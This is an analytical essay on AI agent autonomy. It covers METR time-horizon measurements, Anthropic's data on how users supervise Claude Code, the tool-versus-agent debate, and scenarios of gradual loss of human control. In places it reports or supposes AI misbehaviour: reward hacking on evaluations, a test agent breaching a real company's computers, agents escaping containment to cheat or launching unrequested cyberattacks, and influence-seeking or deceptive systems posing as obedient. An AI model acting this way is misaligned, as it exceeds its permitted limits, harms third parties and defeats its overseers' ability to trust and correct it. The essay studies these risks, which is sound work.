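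Feng and colleagues' levels are the most useful for deciding how closely to watch the assistant. An insurer would also need to know the assistant's efficacy, because even a very persistent and independent assistant can do little harm in a test copy of the shop. Boddy and Joseph suggest that insurers set premiums by an agent's level of agency, but their dimensions leave out efficacy.

General labels such as "agentic" are less informative than any of the scales. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) uses GitHub Copilot as its example of an agentic system, because Copilot follows what a programmer is doing and writes or changes code accordingly. Feng and colleagues consider "copilot" an apt name for their lowest level of autonomy. Both descriptions can be right, since Wissuchek and Zschech are contrasting Copilot with software that only analyses data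 when told to.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, repeats the view that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. That view is plausible if full autonomy means performing all tasks without oversight, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it. It is doubtful under Feng and colleagues' definition, which places even an agent with modest abilities at the highest level if its user can only watch it or switch it off.

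### How long a task a model can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, one of the most widely cited measures of AI agents. METR, the non-profit AI evaluator that published the paper, pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model in a scaffold attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

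If H is the horizon and t is the time a person needs, we can write the curve as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ᵇ)

where b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is four hours and b is 1. The model should then complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore only one hour.

Horizons rose quickly during 2025. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had a horizon of about 1 hour and 50 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By the end of the year, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Nine months later, one of its main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that horizons had since grown about sixfold, which is a doubling every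 three and a half months.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged collection took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). If a model completes most of these, the task length at which its predicted success rate falls to 50% is longer than nearly all the tasks tested, and a few more successes or failures can move the estimate by many hours. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 already ran from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes.

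METR also has no record of a person completing most of the longer tasks, so it estimates how long they would take a person. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) concluded that errors in task lengths probably inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. Using one method, it estimated that correcting these errors would lower the horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

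Even accurate time horizons would be hard to compare. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a constant doubling time need not mean a constant rate of progress.

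METR published new measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities needed for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

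### Why a long horizon does not mean autonomy

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person would need to do it. METR warns that this is not how long an AI agent can act autonomously, and models that succeed are usually several times faster than a person. The horizon also doesn't measure how much freedom a system has in use, because METR gives every model the same freedom, letting it work alone until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text. A model with a ten-hour horizon has very little autonomy in a product whose user directs every step.

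A long horizon is also only limited evidence that a system should be given more autonomy. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who doesn't know which group her task belongs to still has to check the work. According to the note for METR, some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%, and measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths.

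METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained, software can mark the results, and nobody has to consult a colleague. METR later found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on reading the screen than for software and research tasks, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the gap between AI performance on tests and on real work is widening. Using OpenAI's data on its internal work, he finds that the length of task its systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is good evidence against using the chart to forecast what agents will do inside a company. It does not show that METR mismeasured performance on its own tasks, since the messiness of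 real work may make it harder for AI systems.

### How people supervise agents

Usage records show more directly how much autonomy people give these systems. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell slightly.

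The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the product and given it more ambitious work. Anthropic also compares the longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and suggests that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. But as Anthropic acknowledges, the two figures measure different things. METR's figure is based on how long a task takes a person, and a model might finish a five-hour task in 40 minutes without having any unused capacity. Anthropic's internal records are better evidence, because from August to December 2025 its staff intervened less often (3.3 times per session, down from 5.4) while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

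New users let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to a shift from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Another possible explanation is that experienced users choose harder tasks, which need more correction. The data fit both explanations, but only the first implies that supervision remains as effective as before.

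Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. These counts don't show whether it stopped at the right moments, since a system that asks a needless question while making a risky assumption elsewhere would still look cautious.

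Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls from other companies' products that use its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in very simple ones (87%). Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person who was not there, so the true level of supervision is probably lower. However, Anthropic could not see whether anyone reviewed the work later, so its figures may also miss some supervision.

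A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, but users made most of the decisions about what to do. People who knew the subject of their task well got about twelve actions from a typical prompt, compared with five for novices. Expertise seems to let people delegate more at a time, perhaps because they can say precisely what they want.

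The later study covers only interactive sessions, although Anthropic says that a substantial share of Claude Code's use is not interactive. Its measures of autonomy therefore leave out sessions that a program starts every night and whose transcripts nobody reads. The data also come from one company, and nearly half of the tool calls in the earlier study were for software engineering, where people can check results by running tests. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

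Anthropic's researchers are among the people most likely to let its models work autonomously. METR examined the company's research from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that research advances mainly with help from AI and much less through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

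### When an agent exceeds its task

An agent can also act more freely than anyone meant it to. In METR's evaluations, for example, a model may reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Before METR publishes a time horizon, software and people search the runs for signs of reward hacking, then several reviewers check the suspicious runs and correct the scores. Without these checks, a model that cheated on a long task would appear to have a longer time horizon.

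Logs of tool calls often contain too little information to determine whether an agent exceeded its instructions. In Anthropic's data, Claude rated one group of calls, which concerned hidden ways of stealing access keys, 8 out of 10 for autonomy and 6 out of 10 for risk. But Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls came from security tests, where an agent that attacks a practice system is doing what the tester asked.

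Cases are harder to interpret when the test itself goes wrong. Suppose testers ask an agent to find a hidden file on a practice network, but mistakenly leave the network connected to a real company's computers. The agent gets into one of the company's computers while looking for the file. We could say that the agent pursued its assigned goal in a way nobody foresaw, or that the faulty set-up caused the behaviour, because everything the agent could reach looked like part of the exercise.

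Both explanations can be true, because the open connection explains how the agent could reach the company but not why it went there. To find out how much each contributed, the testers could repeat the exercise in a sealed copy of the test environment and tell the agent plainly which computers are off limits. If it stays away from them, the original test probably misled it. If it looks for another way in, it is putting the testers' goal of finding the file ahead of a limit it has been told about, and repairing the connection would remove only one way in. Even then, the agent would not need any goal of its own to behave this way.

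## Why competition is said to turn tools into agents

An AI system that can only give advice cannot break into the wrong company's computers by itself. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then a director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for building such systems, which he called tool AI. He was criticising a research group that hoped to make future superintelligent agents safe by giving them the right goals, and he thought tool AI would be safer.

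Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. In his terms, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can always have the program explain the result instead of acting on it. IBM's Watson, for instance, answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its best candidates with their scores.

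The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he first published in 2016 and later expanded. "Want" is a figure of speech here, since the pressure comes from the people who build and buy the systems. His argument runs as follows:

1. Waiting for a person to approve or carry out each action costs time.
2. Systems that choose their own data, experiments and computations learn and perform better than systems that don't.
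3. Customers and rivals reward speed and performance.
4. Developers will therefore turn tools into agents, unless something stops them.

Developers have a reason to build agents if either the economic claim about waiting or the technical claim about learning is true.

Karnofsky had already heard that teams might build agents to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and that security measures should be used to stop them. But Gwern's argument doesn't require anyone to be unusually greedy, since people who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and most would be glad not to drive there themselves.

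### What waiting for a person costs

Gwern bases the economic claim on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that says speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a human supervisor accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the program can't make the system more than twice as fast.

As an AI system improves, its owner gains more by removing the person who reviews its work. Suppose a coding system takes 20 minutes to write a change and a programmer takes 10 minutes to review it. Dropping the review would cut the total from 30 minutes to 20, so work would go 1.5 times as fast. If a new model writes the change in 2 minutes, dropping the review would cut the total from 12 minutes to 2, so work would go six times as fast.

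Human input may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the programs and chose among their suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution shrank largely to preparing openings.

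His example from business is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning to consider the later effects of its recommendations. One of the new system's developers called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new system still only recommended videos for users to click, so it remained a tool by Karnofsky's definition. But it had become an agent by Butlin's definition, because it learned from the effects of its own outputs. The example shows that a company can profit from training a system on the effects of its outputs, but not that it profits from removing the person who acts on those outputs.

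*Tools want to become agents*, despite its similar title, makes an argument that does not depend on market competition. It imagines someone asking a tool for the best plan within their resources, which include the tool itself. A shopkeeper who asks how to run her warehouse most cheaply may be advised to let the program run it. She can still refuse, but the advice may be correct.

### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

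Gwern offers a short proof of the technical claim. An agent can choose only to communicate, and then it does what a tool would do. Since it can also act when that helps, it can always match or exceed the tool. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. This condition matters a lot in practice, because an assistant that can delete files is no better than one that can't if it sometimes deletes the wrong ones. Its owner may not be able to wait while it learns.

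A stronger argument is that a learner can need far fewer examples if it chooses them itself. For example, engineers might want to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees, at which a seal fails. They would need about a thousand tests to find it to within one degree if they fixed all the tests in advance, but only ten if they started at 512 degrees and used each result to halve the remaining range. Gwern cites theoretical results of this form, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

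But a tool could get the same benefit by displaying "test 512 degrees next" and letting an engineer run the test. Karnofsky made this point in 2012, when he wrote that a tool could report what further data it would collect and why. If only ten tests are needed, the agent's only advantage is speed, so the technical claim is the same as the economic one. But no person could approve ten million tests one by one, so at that scale an agent could learn things that the tool could not.

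AlphaGo learned Go by predicting moves in records of human games, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern notes that programs trained only on human games can respond badly to strategies missing from the records because no competent person would try them. Chai and Railton generalize from AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, whose developers argued that it played better as they removed human input. Because acting on an expectation also tests it, Chai and Railton regard agency as a core part of how AI systems can become more intelligent, as well as something that extends what they can do.

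Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and each game takes little computation to play. Robots can practise in simulations, but Chai and Railton admit that transferring the skills to the physical world is still a significant challenge. A system that negotiates contracts has no simulator that reliably predicts which clause will cause a lawsuit in five years, and a company can't afford a million real lawsuits to train it.

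BrowseComp, a test that OpenAI published in April 2025, gives a rough idea of what training on tool use has added to language models. It contains 1,266 questions whose answers are easy to check but hard to find on the web. GPT-4o answered 0.6% of them without web access and 1.9% with it. Deep Research, a system that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to search the web, answered 51.5%. Access to a browser therefore did very little for a model that had not learned to use one well. The training does not explain the whole difference, because Deep Research also used a stronger reasoning model, and o1, an earlier reasoning model, answered 9.9% without browsing. OpenAI had also trained Deep Research on data meant to make it good at this kind of question.

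Some of the best AI systems learned without acting. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is one of Chai and Railton's examples of systems that people don't usually consider agents. Language models acquired most of their general knowledge by predicting existing text. Gwern later added that he was surprised by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after only this kind of training. He took this as a sign that tools are less safe than they look. It is also evidence against the strong form of his technical claim, because it shows how much a system can learn from records of people's actions.

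He also uses "action" very broadly, to include a network attending to one part of an image more than another, computing for longer on a hard problem, and selecting examples to train on. None of these requires access to money or email. AlphaGo's practice games affected nobody, and Deep Research doesn't change the pages it reads. So a developer could train a system by letting it act millions of times in a closed environment, then sell it as an adviser. The technical claim gives developers a good reason to let systems act during training, but much less reason to let the finished product act for its users.

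### Bounded services

Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that AI may automate nearly everything, including AI development, but sees no need for a general agent to do it. People value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service requires every ability. The online forum LessWrong's entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service in Drexler's sense as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A system that translates a contract and then stops fits this definition, but one that pursues a company's growth indefinitely, by whatever means it finds, does not.

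One objection is that the economy contains too many tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that many would change before the software was ready. Nick Bostrom argued this in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Gwern quotes him. Drexler answers that developing a new service is itself a service, which AI can increasingly perform. Developers can then test the parts separately, compare rival proposals and have one system check another's work for faults, which is harder if everything happens inside a single agent.

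Language models have weakened Drexler's claim that putting general ability into a single system makes it needlessly complex, since the same model can already translate, write code and plan a journey. His distinction between bounded and open-ended work still holds, because a company can give a general model a narrow task and a deadline. However, dividing work into services does not mean that a person checks what passes between them. A shop could use one service to forecast sales, another to choose a supplier and a third to place the order, and the three could run all night without anyone's approval. Drexler proposes services as an alternative to a single agent with open-ended goals, but he does not limit them to giving advice, and he explicitly includes bounded agents among them.

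Drexler agrees that competition favours direct AI control where seconds matter, as in missile defence and financial trading. But he expects senior people to keep their authority over long-term strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and there is usually time to choose among them.

Advanced chess is evidence against Drexler's argument, because the person choosing among excellent options eventually did more harm than good. But chess players agree on what winning is. When a city chooses between a new hospital and a new tram line, the quality of the choice depends partly on whether it reflects what residents care about, so an official who rejects the option the system ranks highest has not necessarily made an error. Drexler's argument is convincing for decisions like this, but much less so for work with a clear measure of success, which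 includes much of what companies buy software to do.

### A system built to explain

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, and his co-authors argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the leading companies' focus on general agents is dangerous. They recommend building a non-agentic "Scientist AI" instead, which would help human researchers and could also serve as a guardrail by checking what agents are about to do.

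Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release about a technical paper, describes a system that would estimate the probability that statements are true by looking for hypotheses that explain the data. Its training would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system could explain why people write what they do without adopting their goals. The training would also never reward an answer for its effects on the world, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance.

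Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail. A high figure may frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and so cause the bank to fail. If developers reward the system whenever its published forecasts come true, it can learn to make forecasts that cause the outcomes they predict. Training does not encourage this behavior if developers reward the system only for how well its hypotheses explain data that its forecasts could not have affected.

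LawZero reports a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system of this kind. That would address the worry that advisers are unsafe, but customers might still prefer agents. The design already partly accommodates people who want a system that acts. When the wider system has to search the web or use a tool, separate code that people can inspect carries out the task, and a guardrail withholds answers it rates as too risky.

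A guardrail can check an action in a fraction of a second, which gives it a commercial advantage over a human supervisor and would avoid most of the delay on which Gwern's economic argument relies. But a company that uses one is still running an agent, with another AI system supervising it where Karnofsky wanted a person. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio told the *Guardian* the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He planned to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system, so nobody knows yet how it would compete.

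### When the tool is the better product

A product that waits for approval can be worth more than one that doesn't if mistakes are expensive. Suppose a company pays an employee €1 to check each order, and she catches nine out of ten mistakes. If the system gets 2% of orders wrong and each mistake costs €200, the check saves 0.02 × 0.9 × €200 = €3.60 per order, which is more than it costs. If a better model gets only 0.2% wrong, the check saves €0.36, which is less than it costs. But if a mistake costs €20,000, as it might with industrial machinery, the check saves €36 per order even with the better model.

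By this calculation, companies should drop human checks first where mistakes cost little, and then for more kinds of work as systems become more reliable. This is consistent with Gwern's claim, which is only that agents will win unless they are considerably worse. The calculation also assumes that the employee keeps paying attention. If she gets used to clicking "approve" and catches only one mistake in ten, the check on the less reliable system saves just €0.40. The company then has a reason to remove the check, although the system makes as many mistakes as before. Gwern also reports a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a tool's summary may leave out an important drawback of the plan it recommends, which even an attentive person could miss.

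Companies can't easily estimate the cost of agents' worst mistakes. Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that agents had recently escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had launched cyber attacks that nobody had asked for. If customers or insurers come to expect such incidents, they may prefer a slower product that can't cause them.

The law can determine whether a company uses an agent. In biomedical research, Drexler points out, law and institutional rules often require human oversight, so a system that worked without it would not do the job its buyer needs. Governments can also block access to a model altogether. Chai and Railton mention that access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was temporarily blocked after the White House intervened. But that case concerned how powerful the models were, and such a rule can restrict an adviser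 as easily as an agent.

Selling a tool doesn't always remove liability either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The chatbot had only given information, and the passenger had bought the ticket himself. A seller has the most protection when the user is a professional with a duty to check the tool's advice, such as a doctor, and much less when the user has good reason to trust it.

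### From chat to agents

At the start of 2023, the best-known AI product, ChatGPT, could only answer in text. Over the next three years, developers added the tools and training that let models act. In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of a model that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which used a web browser to fill in forms and order groceries, and later built the same abilities into ChatGPT. Robots have been slower to reach customers, and in July 2026 Chai and Railton still described them as largely in research and early use.

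Developers gave commercial reasons for this shift. OpenAI said that Operator would save people time on everyday tasks and give businesses new ways to reach customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that month that agents might "join the workforce" during 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Critics give a similar explanation. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), a page on the website of a book that warns against superintelligence, says that companies are building agents because it makes business sense and users want them. According to Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio also says that most leading laboratories are committed to agents because of the prospect of quick profits and lower costs.

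Figures on demand for agents are less informative than they look. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and the polling company Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of AI for businesses were exploring or developing agents. "Exploring" may mean no more than reading about agents, and the survey didn't measure whether the agents earned any money.

Many of the new products still have a person confirm important steps, as Claude Code does by default. Operator was designed to get the user's approval before placing an order or sending an email, and it handed control back to the user to enter passwords and payment details. Neither Karnofsky nor Gwern described agents that pause at certain points in much detail. Karnofsky did suggest that developers might let a tool skip particular human reviews of its data collection once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. He saw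 this as a cautious way to extend a tool's autonomy, but it could also turn a tool into an agent without anyone deciding to build one.

The best evidence for the economic claim is probably Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new users. These users could have kept approving actions themselves, and many chose not to. But they may have done so just to save themselves trouble, whether or not a rival was working faster. The finding is therefore better evidence that waiting is burdensome than that competition forces people to stop waiting.

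Developers have turned tools into agents, as Gwern predicted. This is consistent with his argument that competition would push them to do so, but doesn't confirm it. Models also became much better at long tasks over the same period, and a company with no competitors might have released agents as soon as they worked. Some developers had wanted to build general agents long before they had customers for them. Gwern also set no date and allowed that regulation or fear of disasters might slow or stop the change, so his argument would also have been consistent with chat products lasting another ten years.

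A better test would compare companies that use the same model for the same work, some with compulsory approval and some without. If those that kept it lost customers or had to drop it, that would support Gwern's economic claim. If approval survived for years in work where mistakes were rare and did little harm, that would count against it. The evidence for his technical claim is already mixed. Developers first obtained broadly capable models by training them to predict text and only later trained them to act, which is roughly the reverse of what one would expect if a system had to act in order to become intelligent.

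## Whether decision power will pass to AI systems

A manager who approves every recommendation an AI system makes still has the right to reject the next one. But if she never uses that right, the outcome is the same as if the system had decided alone. Economists studied this kind of arrangement between people long before language agents existed.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors but often little real authority. The directors may in turn follow the top executives, who approve whatever their divisions propose. Decision power, the ability to determine what is actually done, is real authority in this sense.

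Aghion and Tirole explain the gap between the two by who knows what. In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose one of several projects that look alike at first. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Raising either probability takes effort. If the boss knows, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is at most 1. She approves it, because a project she picked blindly might be much worse. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect to gain

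E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

As an invented example, suppose B is 100, α is 0.8 and e is 0.5. If the boss raises E from 0.1 to 0.2, her expected gain rises from 46 to 52. With a better-informed subordinate, for whom e is 0.9, the same effort raises it only from 74.8 to 77.6. The better informed the subordinate is, the less the boss gains by investigating herself, so a sensible boss can lose control without being lazy or deceived. Overload and urgency have a similar effect. For instance, external members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it.

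An AI system can take the subordinate's place in this model without being an agent in any philosophical sense. Suppose a bank's staff approve every loan that a credit-scoring formula recommends. Replacing them with other people who also approve everything would not change which customers get loans, but changing one number in the formula would. The formula determines who gets a loan, although nobody thinks it has beliefs, needs or goals. Here α measures how well the system's top-ranked option suits the bank, and it can be less than 1 just because the formula measures something slightly different from what the bank cares about.

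If the people who wrote a decision formula understand it and can change it, they hold the real authority. Developers have much looser control over a language model, because they can't work out from its weights how it will rank two job applicants. Decision power passes to AI systems to the extent that people can no longer effectively decide what the systems do. If a few people still can, power has become concentrated among them, which is a different problem.

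Aghion and Tirole also argue that bosses have a reason to hand over formal authority, because a subordinate works harder to find good projects if he knows that nobody can overrule him. Software needs no such encouragement, so companies have little to gain by giving it formal authority. We should therefore expect people to keep their titles and keep signing off on decisions even if they lose control, and an organisation chart will not show that loss.

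### The argument for a general loss of control

The claim that AI systems will gain real authority throughout society rests on several premises:

1. AI systems come to make more and more kinds of decision more cheaply, faster or better than people do.
2. Organisations that delegate these decisions outcompete organisations that don't.
3. To save time and money, organisations stop reviewing the decisions.
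4. They come to rely on the systems so heavily that taking the decisions back would be very costly.
5. Markets and governments then need people's work less, and have less reason to serve people's interests.
6. Therefore, decision power passes from people to AI systems, even where people keep the formal right to decide.

Commercial pressure to turn tools into agents would speed up the transfer of decision power to AI systems. But the argument also applies to systems that only give advice, if people nearly always follow it.

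The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He begins by noting that some goals are easier to measure than others. The police can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes, so a system that improves by trial and error will get better at reducing reports, for example by suppressing complaints. In his scenario, people can correct such measures for a while, but the corrections eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand that job to AI systems too. Investors still "own" their companies at this stage, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they are having an effect on the world.

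Christiano also warns of a more sudden danger. Training may produce systems that seek influence, because a system that seeks influence has reason to score well in training. Such systems would be useful and harmless until a war or a serious cyberattack left people unable to recover from many failures at once. Military leaders might then issue an order that nobody carries out.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, tells a story about a "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies buy software to assist their managers, then let it replace the managers. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in a third, banks automate themselves to keep the companies' business. The ending is the same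 each time because competitive pressure drives the process, whichever company takes each step. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and she soon catches up. Persuading a single company to stop would therefore achieve little, so he recommends also reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the theory of evolution to AI systems. The systems vary, companies copy the successful ones, and the others disappear. In Hendrycks's scenario, people check the systems' work carefully at first, then drop the checks "in the name of efficiency" after months or years without needing to correct anything. Selection favours systems with looser rules, because a system that can break the law without getting caught has more options than one that never breaks it, and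 will sometimes make more money. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish, pursuing their own interests with little regard for people. The comparison with evolution is inexact, because people choose which systems to copy, as breeders choose dogs, and they may choose obedient ones. Hendrycks would answer that a deceptive system can pass for an obedient one.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because all three depend on human work. It suggests that people generally underestimate how much this dependence matters, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems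 did the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. This argument doesn't assume that any AI system seeks power.

Governments that got their revenue from AI companies would resemble rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. Culture could also come to depend less on people. Movements that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such movements. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will depend on the government for their living, while the government will no longer depend on them for taxes.

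If developers learned to build AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask, the four versions would be affected differently. This would remove the influence-seekers in Christiano's story and the selfish systems in Hendrycks's. It would also weaken Critch's story, in which nobody fully understands what the automated companies are aiming for, because it is unclear why companies that served their shareholders faithfully would use up the water and farmland those shareholders need. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would still hold, because companies and governments could need people less and less even if every system followed its instructions perfectly.

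### What a human review is worth

As in the earlier example of checking orders, a company has reason to drop human checks once they cost more than the mistakes they prevent. How soon it reaches that point depends on who pays for the mistakes. Suppose, as an illustration, that an AI system decides 1,000 requests for refunds a day, and employees who cost $40 an hour spend three minutes checking each one. The checks take 50 hours and cost $2,000 a day. If 1% of the decisions are wrong and the employees catch 80% of those, they catch eight errors a day. Review therefore pays only if an error costs the company more than

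$2,000 ÷ 8 = $250

An error may cost the company much less than it costs the customer. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a customer $1,000 but the company only $100, because few customers complain. Review would cost $2,000 a day and save customers $8,000, but it would save the company only $800, so the company has a reason to stop reviewing. A company that bears only a tenth of the harm will pay for full review only if each error causes more than $2,500 of harm.

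Liability can reverse this result. If half of the customers can recover their whole loss in court, each error costs the company another $500 on average, for a total of $600. Review then saves the company $4,800 a day, well above its $2,000 cost. The same reasoning applies to harm to people who never deal with the company, such as the neighbours of a factory. They can't take their business elsewhere, so without liability or regulation, the company leaves their losses out of its calculation.

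The company could also review only some decisions. Suppose the system can flag the 100 decisions it is least certain about, and these contain half of the errors. Checking them costs $200 and catches four errors, at $50 each. Checking the other 900 costs $1,800 and catches another four, at $450 each. If an error costs the company $100, it should review only the flagged decisions. People would then keep real authority over a tenth of the decisions, but the system would determine which ones.

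### Slow adoption and small profits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI systems will take over decisions quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed societies. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building products on it, and both from the later stages when people start to use the products and then adapt to them. He sees a big gap between a method, such as language models, and a product, such as an AI code editor, because we can't tell from tests of a model whether a product is useful.

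Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, they argue that control lies mainly with people and organisations, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work. This forecast about jobs could come true even if people lost real authority. Someone who supervises 50 systems has less time to learn about each than someone who supervises five, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded boss approves many proposals that she would have rejected if she had known more. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people can control a system without judging each of its decisions. For example, a company can cap a purchasing system's daily spending without examining any of its orders.

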